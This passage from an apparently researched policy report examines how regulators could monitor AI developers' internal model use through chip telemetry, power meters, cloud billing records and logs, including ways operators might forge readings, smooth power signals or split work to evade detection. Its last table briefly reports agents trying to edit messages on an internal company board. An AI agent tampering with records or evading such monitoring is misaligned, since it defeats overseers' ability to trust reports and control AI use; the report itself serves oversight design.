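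A classifier can do badly on unfamiliar work. When Kimpson applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to the new recordings, one flagged all of the prompt-reading inference as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it but missed one form of hidden training entirely. Agents that repeatedly read long files and command results could produce a lot of prompt-reading inference, so the laboratory false-positive rate of 3.06% is a poor guide to how often a classifier would mistake inference for training at a developer running thousands of agents.

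Better data would help researchers identify training from telemetry. A proposal published in September 2026 called for a public observatory of GPU telemetry, in which publicly funded computing centers would publish their chips' readings, labeled with what the chips were doing. One candidate for the first contribution is Alps, a Swiss machine with more than 10,000 GPUs, on which researchers train the open model Apertus. Such data is hard to get elsewhere because commercial developers with clusters this large probably wouldn't publish the labels, and most researchers can label runs on only a few chips.

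Public centers would join voluntarily, so the observatory would collect data from operators that few regulators suspect of wrongdoing. The data could still show what normal work looks like on a large cluster and how often a classifier mislabels it. But an operator trying to imitate normal work could study the same data, and the observatory would not prevent anyone from forging readings elsewhere.

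### Which model, and for whom

Even if the readings were genuine and the classifier never made a mistake, a checker would learn only which chips were training and when. This could help her test the developer's other records. If the scheduler's record listed 600 chips as running inference but their telemetry showed training, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy. She might also get early warning of a new model, since training has to come before internal use. But she couldn't tell which model the chips were training, or whether anyone had approved it.

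*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checks an operator's claims about the size of the model it is using for inference. It compares them with detailed performance counters, which record things such as the arithmetic done and the bytes loaded by each small program that runs on the chip. The project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests on three types of GPU in which the claimed size was 25% above or below the true one. This method could help a checker if a developer said its chips were serving a small released model when they were running a much larger unreleased one.

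According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave identifies families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy but adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. That is too slow for continuous monitoring, although an inspector could use Wave for occasional spot checks. Wave estimates a model's size but does not identify its weights. Two snapshots of one model have the same size, and a released model and its unreleased successor may too, so a developer could switch between them without changing the estimate.

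No experiment of this kind has tried to establish who an inference job serves, and it is hard to see how one could. The chip does the same arithmetic for identical prompts from a customer and from the developer's own staff. Suppose a developer records that 800 of its chips served customers and 200 served staff, all running the same model on similar requests. If 200 had actually served customers and 800 had served staff, the telemetry from all 1,000 chips could look exactly the same.

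## Data-center power data, and why internal inference is harder to see than training

A regulator can own, seal and read a power meter on a rack or building without relying on the developer's software, which avoids a serious weakness of chip telemetry. The measurement is much coarser, though, because it combines the power use of dozens or thousands of chips. A large pretraining run affects a site's power use so distinctively that it can show up in the surrounding grid. Staff and agents running a finished model have no such effect, and at the scale developers have reported so far, they account for only a small part of a large site's load.

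### What instruments outside the chip can measure

A data center usually takes its power from the grid through a substation. Transformers and distribution units then carry it to racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. An operator can put a meter at any of these points. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so the load on the cooling system is a second, slower measure of the same activity.

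| Where | What it shows | Who usually holds the record | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | Power of a few dozen accelerators | Data-center operator | A large site has thousands of racks |
| Building | Combined power of every job inside | Data-center operator | Separate jobs merge into one number |
| Grid connection | Power the site takes from the grid | Utility or grid operator | Billing data often covers 15 minutes or more per reading, and leaves out on-site generators |
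| Cooling | Heat removed by water or air | Data-center operator | Lags behind the computing by minutes and varies with the weather |
| Satellite images | Buildings, substations and cooling equipment | Anyone who buys the images | Shows capacity much better than use |

The utility's record is the most interesting one for a regulator because neither the developer nor its landlord controls it. Utilities also keep it for their own billing.

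*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) includes power meters among the sensors that inspectors could add to existing data centers. It treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Images could help an investigator find an undeclared data center or estimate a site's capacity from the size of its substation and cooling equipment, but they can't show what the machines are doing. The paper also limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which covers frontier training but misses a good deal of internal use that is smaller or shorter.

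### Training and inference compared

The table compares a large pretraining run with inference for many users.

| | Pretraining run | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chips working in step | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Only those that share one copy of the model, often a single server or rack |
| Duration | Weeks or months | Seconds or minutes per request, in a service that runs indefinitely |
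| Network traffic | Heavy among all the chips, at every step | Heavy only among chips that share a copy |
| Power from second to second | Regular cycle of peaks and dips | Irregular changes that mostly cancel out |
| Power over a day | High and roughly level | Follows users' waking and working hours |

The differences in network traffic and power follow mostly from the number of chips working in step. In pretraining, each group of chips processes its own batch of text, and then all the groups combine their proposed changes to the weights before any can continue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the main distinction from inference, in which separate batches have nothing to share. For a model with a trillion weights, at 2 bytes per change, the groups have about 2 terabytes of changes to combine at every step. A good home internet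 connection could carry all the text that 30,000 agents write at the rate assumed earlier for storage costs. A checker who measured traffic in and out of a building would therefore learn little about either kind of work. She would need to monitor the links between the chips, which would be much more intrusive.

Chips draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they wait for one another, so a training run's power rises and falls with each step. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100 GPUs while it trained an image classifier and a language model with 13 billion parameters. The server peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts, even though the GPUs were almost fully busy. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025)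 used similar measurements from two facilities. The highest average for a server was 7.79 kilowatts, and the power draw of larger neural networks followed a square wave, alternating between high demand and troughs.

The troughs matter little in one server, but in a large run every server has them at the same moment. *EasyRider* (2026), which concerns equipment for smoothing such swings, contrasts this with an ordinary cloud data center, where many millions of small jobs start at different times and total power changes over minutes or hours. Large training clusters may lose 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second, and can do so every few seconds. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, power across the data center jumped by tens of megawatts. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that the same step appears in the distribution units, the substation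 and the grid connection, because the job stays in lockstep throughout the site. The effect may also appear further away. According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), grid-monitoring reports have linked AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second.

The best public comparison of training and inference in a working fleet is *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), a study of language-model clusters at Microsoft Azure. It first circulated in 2023, so it describes older chips and smaller models. According to *training vs inference*, a page of technical notes that quotes the study's main measurements, power in training clusters changed by up to 37.5% of the available capacity within two seconds, against at most 9% in inference clusters. Inference power followed a daily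 pattern because people were using the models interactively, but it was fairly steady from one second to the next.

During inference, a server's power rises and falls as requests arrive, because reading a prompt draws more power than writing the answer. The requests are independent, so one server's peak tends to coincide with another's lull. Patel and colleagues found that inference clusters therefore left about 20% of their provisioned power unused even at peak. Training clusters left only about 3%, according to the summary in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). Patel and colleagues proposed using the slack in inference clusters to install roughly 30% more servers. A rise in an inference site's power may therefore mean only that the operator has added machines.

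### Detecting the training cycle from a building's meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* used a simulation to test whether a meter on a whole facility could detect this cycle. The simulated run alternated between computing and communicating about once a second, and drew roughly 30% less power while communicating. Real cycles drift, because each step has to wait for the slowest chip, and overheating or a congested network can slow the whole run for hours. The detection rate of a test for a fixed frequency therefore fell from 98% to 23% when the simulated cycle drifted substantially. The paper instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts.

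This method detected at least 96% of large runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods without one. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A utility's billing data, with perhaps one reading every 15 minutes, would be useless for this, although the utility could install a faster meter at the same point.

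Under continuous monitoring, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site running only inference, since a day has 288 five-minute periods. The researchers combined the results from a whole day, which reduced false alarms to about one site in a thousand per day. An operator who deliberately disrupted the cycle could still sometimes avoid detection, but in the simulation the most effective ways of doing so wasted a great deal of computation.

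These results come entirely from simulated data. The training part of the model rests on published measurements, but the researchers had to devise the inference part and couldn't check it against a real facility. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also notes the lack of real data on such fluctuations. Operators consider the data commercially sensitive, so a regulator with the legal power to obtain it could probably improve on the published research quickly.

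Legitimate engineering could also remove the signal. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes how a single pretraining job can cause power swings across an entire site, which may endanger the grid or damage equipment. The engineers wrote software to even out the power, and the pulses disappeared completely on a very large training cluster. Grid operators have good reason to demand such measures, so a smooth power curve at a large site is weak evidence that nobody is training there. A checker would need to know what smoothing the site operator uses and, ideally, measure power on the chips' side of any smoothing equipment.

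### What makes internal inference the hard case

A building's power meter combines staff and customer requests into one total, just as a chip's counters do. Even if the site runs a different model for each group, a checker can't separate them from the meter reading unless the operator keeps each model on its own racks and identifies which is which. The checker would still have to trust the operator's list.

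A developer can also spread internal inference across data centers. Pretraining needs fast links among all its chips, which for now makes it difficult to divide a large run among distant sites. Requests to a finished model don't depend on one another, so a developer could serve a tenth of its staff's requests from each of ten data centers, and each site's power would change by a tenth as much as if one site served them all. Ordinary load-balancing software spreads requests this way by sending each one wherever there is room, so a developer may do it without trying to hide anything.

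The timing of internal work is also flexible. Customers expect answers within seconds, but an agent testing variations of a training script can often wait until 3 a.m., when chips are idle. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers could run in parallel around the clock, limited only by available compute. Such work would add a constant amount to a site's load or fill the quiet hours, while staff talking to a model during the day would add to the peak that customers already cause.

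Existing research and rules offer little help because both focus on training. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* leaves inference out of its model of AI power demand on the grounds that it is small, intermittent and hosted on separate low-power equipment. That simplification was reasonable for a study of grid stability in 2025, but it doesn't fit a company that runs tens of thousands of agents day and night. Ansari finds the same gap in regulation, where compute thresholds trigger duties for training but not for inference.

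### Reinforcement learning and generated data

Reinforcement learning is difficult to classify as either training or inference. Suppose a developer assigns 10,000 accelerators to it, with 8,000 running copies of the model that attempt tasks and 2,000 using the graded results to update the weights. This split is an assumption, because developers rarely publish it and it varies with the task. The 8,000 are physically doing inference. They don't work in step, and their power draw looks like that of chips serving customers. Only the 2,000 would show a training cycle, and even that might be hard to pick out at a large site.

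If the same chips switch between generating attempts and updating the model, a meter might show power use alternating between irregular and regular periods. Each round could last minutes or hours, depending on how long the attempts take. A detector that looked for a cycle of about a second would find it only during the updates.

Generating training data further blurs the distinction between training and inference. A model might write millions of example solutions for its successor to learn from weeks later. No weights change in the meantime, so even a perfect classifier would report inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* warns that testing a model on large sets of questions may repeat the same steps so regularly that it resembles training, as may a group of servers that only reads prompts. A regulator could therefore be alerted to permitted testing but miss the production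 of training data for an undeclared model.

The amount of internal inference a developer reports depends as much on the definition of internal use as on the measurement. The 8,000 chips count as internal use under this reference's definition because they are running the developer's own model for its own work, but many people would describe them as part of a training run. If another 3,000 chips were serving staff and their agents, the developer could truthfully report that either 3,000 or 11,000 chips were doing internal inference. A reporting rule should therefore require separate totals for reinforcement learning, data generation and evaluation, so that developers don't decide whether to include them.

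### An estimate for 30,000 agents

Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform can be used to estimate how much of a large data center such use might occupy. The estimate relies on assumptions because Anthropic has not published the number of accelerators involved.

The first is that each agent writes 50 tokens a second on average, the same rate used earlier to estimate storage. The second is that an accelerator serving a large model to many callers generates 500 tokens a second. This is the least certain number in the calculation. It depends on the size of the model, the type of chip and how many requests the engine combines in a batch, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The agents would then need

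30,000 × 50 ÷ 500 = 3,000 accelerators,

so each accelerator would serve ten agents.

If the site has 200,000 accelerators and draws about 300 megawatts at full load, each accelerator accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the site's other power use. Measurements by Latif and colleagues make this plausible for H100-class chips. Their server peaked at 1.05 kilowatts per GPU, which leaves 0.45 kilowatts for cooling, networking and losses in the power supply. Newer chips often draw more, so 200,000 of them would probably need a larger supply. In this example, the agents would occupy 1.5% of the site's accelerators and account for about 4.5 megawatts.

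The table shows what happens when the two uncertain assumptions change together.

| Case | Tokens per second, each agent | Tokens per second, each accelerator | Accelerators | Share of site | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.3% | 0.9 MW |
| Middle | 50 | 500 | 3,000 | 1.5% | 4.5 MW |
| High | 100 | 100 | 30,000 | 15% | 45 MW |

Processing the agents' input also takes accelerators. If each agent takes a step every 80 seconds and has 10,000 new input tokens each time, together they need 3.75 million input tokens processed a second. An accelerator can process input much faster than it can generate output. At an assumed 5,000 input tokens a second, this would take another 750 accelerators and bring the middle case to 1.9% of the site. Without caching, the engine would have to process each agent's full history at every step. If that history were 100,000 tokens, input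 alone would take 7,500 accelerators, and the total would reach about 5%.

In the middle case, a very large amount of work by agents would barely affect the power reading. The 9% changes that Patel and colleagues observed in inference clusters would amount to 27 megawatts at this site, six times the power used by all the agents. At the same rates, it would take about 2 million agents to fill the site. The agents' arrival would stand out only in the high case, in which each agent needs its own accelerator.

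A regulator who worries that agents are taking over AI research will want to know about the 3,000 accelerators that serve them, even if they use a small share of the power, because much of what the agents write may be code for the next model. The estimate covers only one platform at one company in August. Anthropic probably has more than one site, which would make the agents' share of its total compute even smaller.

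### Whether a large shift to internal use would show

The daily rhythm of customer demand offers the best chance of detecting a change from outside. Suppose the same site does nothing but inference. Customers keep 150,000 accelerators busy in the afternoon and 75,000 before dawn. A busy accelerator accounts for 1.5 kilowatts and an idle one for 0.5, including its share of the equipment that stays on. (An idle chip uses less than that by itself. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 63 and 96 watts on an idle A100, depending on what it had just been doing.)

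| Situation | Afternoon | Before dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 250 MW | 175 MW |
| Customers and 30,000 agents, day and night (3,000 accelerators) | 253 MW | 178 MW |
| Customers, with internal work on 75,000 more accelerators before dawn | 250 MW | 250 MW |

The agents add 3 megawatts by using accelerators that would otherwise be idle. A 2% rise in afternoon customer use would add the same amount, and that could happen from one Tuesday to the next. But if the developer put internal work on all the accelerators that normally fall idle at night, the 75-megawatt dip would vanish. Hourly readings from the utility would be enough to show this, given several months of earlier readings for comparison, whereas detecting a training cycle requires a fast meter.

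A checker who saw the dip disappear would still have to rule out other causes. The developer might have won customers in Asia, whose working day falls during the American night, or begun discounting requests that can wait until then. Its customers might be running their own agents all night. It might also have started sending this site requests that another site used to handle. Readings from all the developer's sites would settle this last possibility, because the load at the other site should have fallen. To rule out the others, the checker would need hourly records of customer usage.

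Some public data could help her judge what customer demand normally looks like. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* lists Microsoft records of more than 44 million inference requests over nine days, and another set of more than 10 million requests over 213 days from a regional Azure OpenAI service. No developer appears to have published similar records of requests from its own staff and agents, so she would have little basis for predicting internal use at any given hour.

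The method fails altogether if the site has no idle chips. A developer short of compute will try to keep every accelerator busy, so any internal work displaces something else. If it moved 50,000 accelerators from serving customers to running its own agents, the site would draw about the same power. Customers might notice slower service or lower usage limits before anyone learned anything from the power data.

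A move from pretraining to internal inference would be easier to detect. When a large run ended, the regular power cycle would stop. If the site's power use stayed high, the chips must have been given other work, and a checker would know which date to ask about. The new work might be the company's agents, a product launch or a round of reinforcement learning, and the meter couldn't show which.

Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations could use public sources to estimate how developers divide their compute. Power data could improve estimates of a site's total activity, since a site with 200,000 accelerators can't have all of them fully busy if it draws 175 megawatts. This limit is loose because the energy needed for a given amount of computation varies, as Kimpson and colleagues showed. Power data adds almost nothing to estimates of how compute is divided between staff and customers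 unless the checker already has a trustworthy figure for one of the two.

The meter is much more useful for checking a promise to stop. Suppose a developer agreed to suspend all work at a site after an incident. Power should fall within minutes to the level needed for idle machines and cooling, about 100 megawatts in the example, and stay there. If it remained at 250 megawatts, the inspector could see that without reading any logs, and the developer would have to explain why. A promise to suspend only internal use at a site that still serves customers would be harder to check, because power might fall by just 3 megawatts and customer use could make up the difference by the next afternoon.

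## Cloud providers as independent record-keepers

A developer that rents its accelerators leaves records with the compute provider, which has to track how many chips each customer had and for how long in order to bill them. The customer can't edit those records. Some researchers have therefore proposed that governments treat compute providers somewhat like banks, which keep records on their customers and report suspicious activity. They mostly had large training runs in mind, and the case is weaker for developers' internal use of their models.

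### The four roles of a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for cloud providers. As a securer, a provider protects buildings, networks and hardware, which helps prevent the theft of model weights. As a record-keeper, it retains high-level information about who used its machines and how much. As a verifier, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their work matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers that break the rules. In many cases providers would give their records to the government only in response to a legal demand, though a regulator might require them to report very large training runs automatically.

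Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for providers to keep records and close accounts, because they already do both. They think providers could probably also work out the rough type and size of a large workload. But a provider can't tell which model a customer is running, or on what data, without reading the customer's code or data.

This limits enforcement against internal use. If a developer's staff were using an unreleased model without approval, the provider couldn't switch off that model alone unless the developer had kept it on separate servers and told the provider which ones. The provider could close the account, but that might cut off millions of customers, which a regulator would seldom want. Record-keeping is therefore the most useful of the four roles for overseeing internal use.

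### What a provider sees without reading customer data

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Often, by giving false details | Which company is renting |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all | The most computation the customer could have done |
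| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the cluster working | Yes, probably at some cost in performance | Whether many chips are working on one job |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, probably at some cost in performance | How hard the chips work, and perhaps whether they are training |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | Not applicable | Which model ran, and for what |

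The table is based on work by Heim and colleagues, who used published privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. These sources are reasonable evidence of what providers collect but weaker evidence of how long they keep it, since providers set retention periods to suit their own business and legal needs.

The billing data gives what the paper calls a compute budget, an upper limit on what a customer could have done. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 accelerators for 30 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. The limit is

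20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Chips typically run well below their peak speed during training. Assuming 40% of peak, the month's total would be about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer using only this cluster would need nearly five months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the US reporting threshold in 2024. The provider can rule out a larger run without examining any jobs.

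The type of work is harder to establish. A request for tens of thousands of accelerators with fast links between them suggests training, and low external traffic supports that interpretation. Classifiers can add to this evidence, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Which developers rent their chips

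Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of a share offering, disclosed an unusual amount about the company's suppliers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* gives the main commitments in the prospectus. The relationships in the table come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* and Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

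| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Relationship to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Supplier, investor, reseller and competitor |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Supplier, and parent of the competitor xAI |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Supplier, investor, reseller and competitor |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | Supplier |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Supplier, reseller and competitor |
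| Lambda | $41.3 billion | Supplier |

These six commitments total $488 billion. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing power and chip deals that it largely can't back out of, so at least $400 billion is going to chipmakers, smaller providers and others.

OpenAI also depends on outside suppliers. Microsoft was its main provider for years, and in 2025 it signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. The public has no comparable list of OpenAI's current commitments because the company has postponed its own share offering until 2027.

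Google and Meta have the money and credit to buy chips and build data centers, and they run most of their work on their own machines, though Meta also rents some capacity. xAI built its own data centers too, and its parent company now rents some capacity to Anthropic. At these three developers, the provider and the customer are largely the same company. Heim and colleagues anticipated this and argue that a company shouldn't escape a rule by calling its use of its own chips internal. Even if a rule requires such a company to keep records, those records won't be independent.

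The line between renting and owning chips is also becoming less clear. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic buys some chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for sites that other companies operate, and helps design those sites. Unlike a cloud company, an operator that houses a developer's own chips has no reason to bill for accelerator-hours, although it knows how much power and cooling the chips use. The most reliable record in the table above may therefore not exist for these sites.

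Anthropic may also be securing its own power. CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* describes a deal for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, which Reuters couldn't verify. At the 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator assumed earlier, that would supply more than a million accelerators. The utility's meter wouldn't record this electricity, but the gas supplier would have billing records for the fuel.

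### Inside a dedicated cluster

Even when the provider owns the chips, what it can see depends on how it rents them out. If it rents out virtual machines, it can read the chips' counters itself. But a large AI developer generally has whole servers to itself and may rent them as "bare metal", which makes the developer responsible for all the software on them, including any that reads the counters.

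A cloud provider runs the network that connects a developer's servers, and its switches can record how much data each server sends, when, and to which other server. Large training runs need far more servers working together than inference does, so a provider that kept these records could probably estimate how many of a developer's chips were doing inference in a given week. The provider's contract would have to permit this, but many providers already collect similar data to maintain their clusters.

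Confidential computing uses protected areas of a chip to hide code and data from the machine's owner, so a developer that adopts it shows its provider even less. The same hardware can also issue attestations, which Heim and colleagues suggest a customer could use to prove something specific about its work, such as which test it ran on a model, without revealing anything else. If this worked for model weights, a provider could keep a signed record of which model ran on its machines. In 2024, however, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

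### Staff and customers on the same chips

Estimating a developer's total inference doesn't reveal how much of it was internal. Ansari argues that the case for using providers as intermediaries carries over from training to inference, but that nobody has worked out how this would operate. Identifying the customers behind large numbers of small, automated requests is much harder than identifying a company that rents a cluster for months. For internal use, identifying the renter is the easy part, because providers already know OpenAI and Anthropic as customers.

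A cloud provider can use its own sales records to partly estimate how much of a developer's computing goes to internal use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, so they can count the tokens customers buy through them. If Amazon resold 10 trillion tokens in a month and Anthropic claimed that customers had used 12 trillion through Amazon's platform, Amazon could easily spot the discrepancy. But Anthropic also sells access directly, and those requests may run on the same rented chips without the provider knowing who sent them.

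The other clue to internal use is where network traffic goes. Answers to customers leave the developer's network, while an agent that edits the company's code may never send anything outside it. Providers measure the data moving in and out of a cluster and sometimes charge for it. However, text uses so little capacity that other traffic could easily hide it, and staff who use the public version of a product look the same as customers.

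A regulator could make the provider's records more useful by requiring developers to run internal work under separate accounts, so that the records showed a monthly figure for each account. The developer would still decide which requests went to which account, so the provider could confirm the total but not how much of it was internal work. The provider could spot only crude errors, such as an "internal" account that received most of its requests from the public internet.

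### Investors, resellers and competitors

Several cloud providers clearly have a reason to protect the developer, which weakens the argument for using them as record-keepers. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a provider and a developer are the same firm or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress. They call for more outside scrutiny in such cases, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on the partnerships. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024.

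Anthropic concedes in its filing that its suppliers' overlapping roles can create incentives that don't fully match its own, Observer reports. For instance, a cloud company that sells its own AI might give its own teams priority when chips are scarce. This rivalry could make a provider more willing to give evidence about a developer, but it would also make developers reluctant to let the provider collect detailed records about their research.

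Smaller providers don't necessarily have more freedom. Fluidstack and Lambda don't compete with Anthropic in developing frontier models, but their contracts, worth $50 billion and $41.3 billion, probably matter far more to them than Anthropic's business does to Amazon. SpaceX also has a lot to lose. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was delivered, which Anthropic expected in December. Observer reported in October that Anthropic could largely cancel the arrangement with 90 days' notice. A provider that volunteered an embarrassing report could lose such a customer to one that kept quiet, so any duty to report would have to apply to all providers.

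Billing records are more trustworthy than the ties between cloud providers and AI developers suggest. The provider wants a higher bill and the developer wants a lower one, so each has a reason to correct errors that favor the other. To hide a large amount of computing, the two companies would have to agree on a false invoice and record it in both sets of accounts, which outside auditors examine.

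The main weakness of an invoice is that it may not measure use. Observer reports that about 80% of Anthropic's contractual obligations are non-cancelable or require payment whether or not the company uses what it bought. Under such a contract, the bill is the same whether the chips sat idle all month or agents kept them busy day and night. To measure use, a regulator would need readings of how busy the chips were. Those readings lack the check that makes invoices credible, because nobody has to agree on them before paying.

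### Work split among accounts and providers

A developer could try to avoid a reporting threshold by dividing its work so that no single provider saw all of it. Banks call a similar practice structuring, in which a customer breaks one large cash deposit into several small ones. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers how regulators could detect structuring in AI training, whether a developer runs the parts one after another, runs them at the same time in different places, or disguises the work as something else.

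They propose pooling records. Each provider verifies its customers' identities and reports large jobs to a central body under an identifier instead of a name. Jobs attract attention far below the legal threshold. If the law covers runs of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest looking at jobs from 10²⁴. The central body then adds up each customer's jobs over different periods. If a customer ran a job of 4 × 10²⁵ operations at each of three providers, no single job would cross the threshold, but the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶.

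The central body also checks how fast the customer is computing. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wouldn't wait more than about 18 months for a new model because competitors would overtake it, so slowing a run enough to escape notice would defeat its purpose. For jobs that run at the same time, the body checks how much data they exchange, because the parts of one training run normally have to share their updates. Any match leads to an inspection, but the method would not by itself establish that anyone had broken a rule.

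The paper's argument is analytical, and the method wasn't tested on providers' real records. The paper acknowledges that the method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a frontier model almost independently. It also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. That was a fair assumption for a single huge run, but Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts and now considers sites as small as 50 megawatts. Such a site could power about 33,000 accelerators, eleven times the middle estimate of the number used by the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform. A pool that left out one small site could therefore miss all of that internal use.

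The method would flag the largest developers almost constantly. Under the same assumptions as before, a company with 100,000 accelerators performs 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, whatever the workload. Its inference could also trigger an inspection, because a high total or a high speed is enough for a job to count as possible training. Such frequent flags are acceptable if the aim is to find an unknown frontier developer, but a regulator would learn little from them about known ones.

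A developer can also spread internal inference requests across providers without the data exchange between servers that would link the parts of a training run. Adding up each customer's use across providers, the simple part of the proposal, would still work.

### US rules on cloud reporting

The United States briefly had the beginnings of such a system. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order also directed the Department of Commerce to require cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the requirement to report training runs.

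Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 that would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential for malicious use. Critics said the identity checks would do little to stop cyberattacks, would harm privacy and would put US providers at a disadvantage. Commerce had still not issued a final rule when the executive order was revoked a year later. The identity checks also rested on an older order from January 2021, which the revocation left in place. The rule appears to remain a proposal.

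Neither measure would have revealed much about internal use. The reporting threshold for developers applied only to training, and owners of large clusters had to report their hardware but not how they used it. The proposed cloud rule covered only foreign customers, which excluded American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to domestic developers, but Congress would probably have to pass a new law to allow this. The emergency powers behind the proposed rule apply to dealings with foreigners, and the powers behind the developers' reports don't provide a permanent system for checking them.

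### What a workable duty would require

A useful law could require much less of providers than these proposals do. Any company that rents or houses more than 1,000 accelerators for an AI developer could be required to keep monthly records for a fixed period, such as three years. A threshold based on the size of training runs would be far too high. At the middle estimate of 3,000 accelerators, 30,000 agents would use about 2.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. That is roughly 8 × 10²⁴ peak operations, less than a tenth of the old US reporting threshold.

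The record could be short. The table shows what a regulator might receive about one invented developer for a 30-day month.

| Provider | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours available | Accelerator-hours busy | Largest group working together | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company 1 | 60,000 | 43.2 million | 36.7 million | 32,000 | Provider |
| Cloud company 2 | 30,000 | 21.6 million | 15.1 million | 512 | Provider |
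| Data-center landlord | 10,000 | 7.2 million | unknown | unknown | Developer |

The regulator would learn that the developer had 100,000 accelerators and was probably training a model at cloud company 1, while its work at cloud company 2 looked more like inference. The landlord's site could have run more than three times the work of the 30,000 agents in the earlier estimate. The landlord can't say what the chips did, but it could report the site's power use. Given the earlier power figures for busy and idle accelerators, an average of 12 megawatts would suggest, very roughly, that the chips were busy about 70% of the time.

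The law would have to define the customer broadly enough to include subsidiaries and contractors that rent machines on a developer's behalf. It would also have to settle who reports when one provider rents machines from another, or the regulator would count the same chips twice. It would need to state explicitly how it applies to sites abroad, where the host government may object. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after struggling to obtain data that American providers stored in other countries.

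Providers should send these records to a regulator rather than to one another. Seferis and Fist would allow either, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft would learn a lot about their competitors from a shared pool. Replacing names with identifiers would offer little protection, because anyone in the industry could guess which customer had 200,000 accelerators. But monthly totals for a company contain almost no personal data, so the duty would avoid most of the privacy objections to keeping the text of prompts.

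When a developer owns its data centers, its infrastructure division could keep the monthly record that a cloud provider would otherwise keep, with a senior executive signing it and an outside auditor comparing it with the machines on site. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections for these companies, and point to banking regulators' experience with corporations that run their own banks. They also propose a registry of advanced chip sales, from which an inspector could learn how many chips to expect. Meta and xAI buy accelerators from Nvidia, which has its own record of what it delivered. Google designs its own chips with help from Broadcom, which is one company the inspector could ask. The utility can supply the site's power readings. These companies could confirm how many chips the developer has and roughly how heavily it uses them, but the inspector would need the developer's own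 logs to see how many hours went to staff and agents.

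## Detecting altered, deleted or missing logs

Developers keep their logs on machines they control, so an inspector who relies on those logs needs to know whether any entries have been altered or deleted, and whether the systems recorded everything that happened. Cryptography is very good at detecting alterations and deletions, but it can't show whether an event was never logged.

### Four ways a log can fail

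The table applies four failures to job 501 from the earlier invented example, in which someone used model B through a shared account before the safety committee approved it.

| Failure | What it would look like for job 501 | Similar event in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes an entry | The token count drops from 15 million to 5 million | Agents tried to edit messages on OpenAI's internal board, apparently without success |
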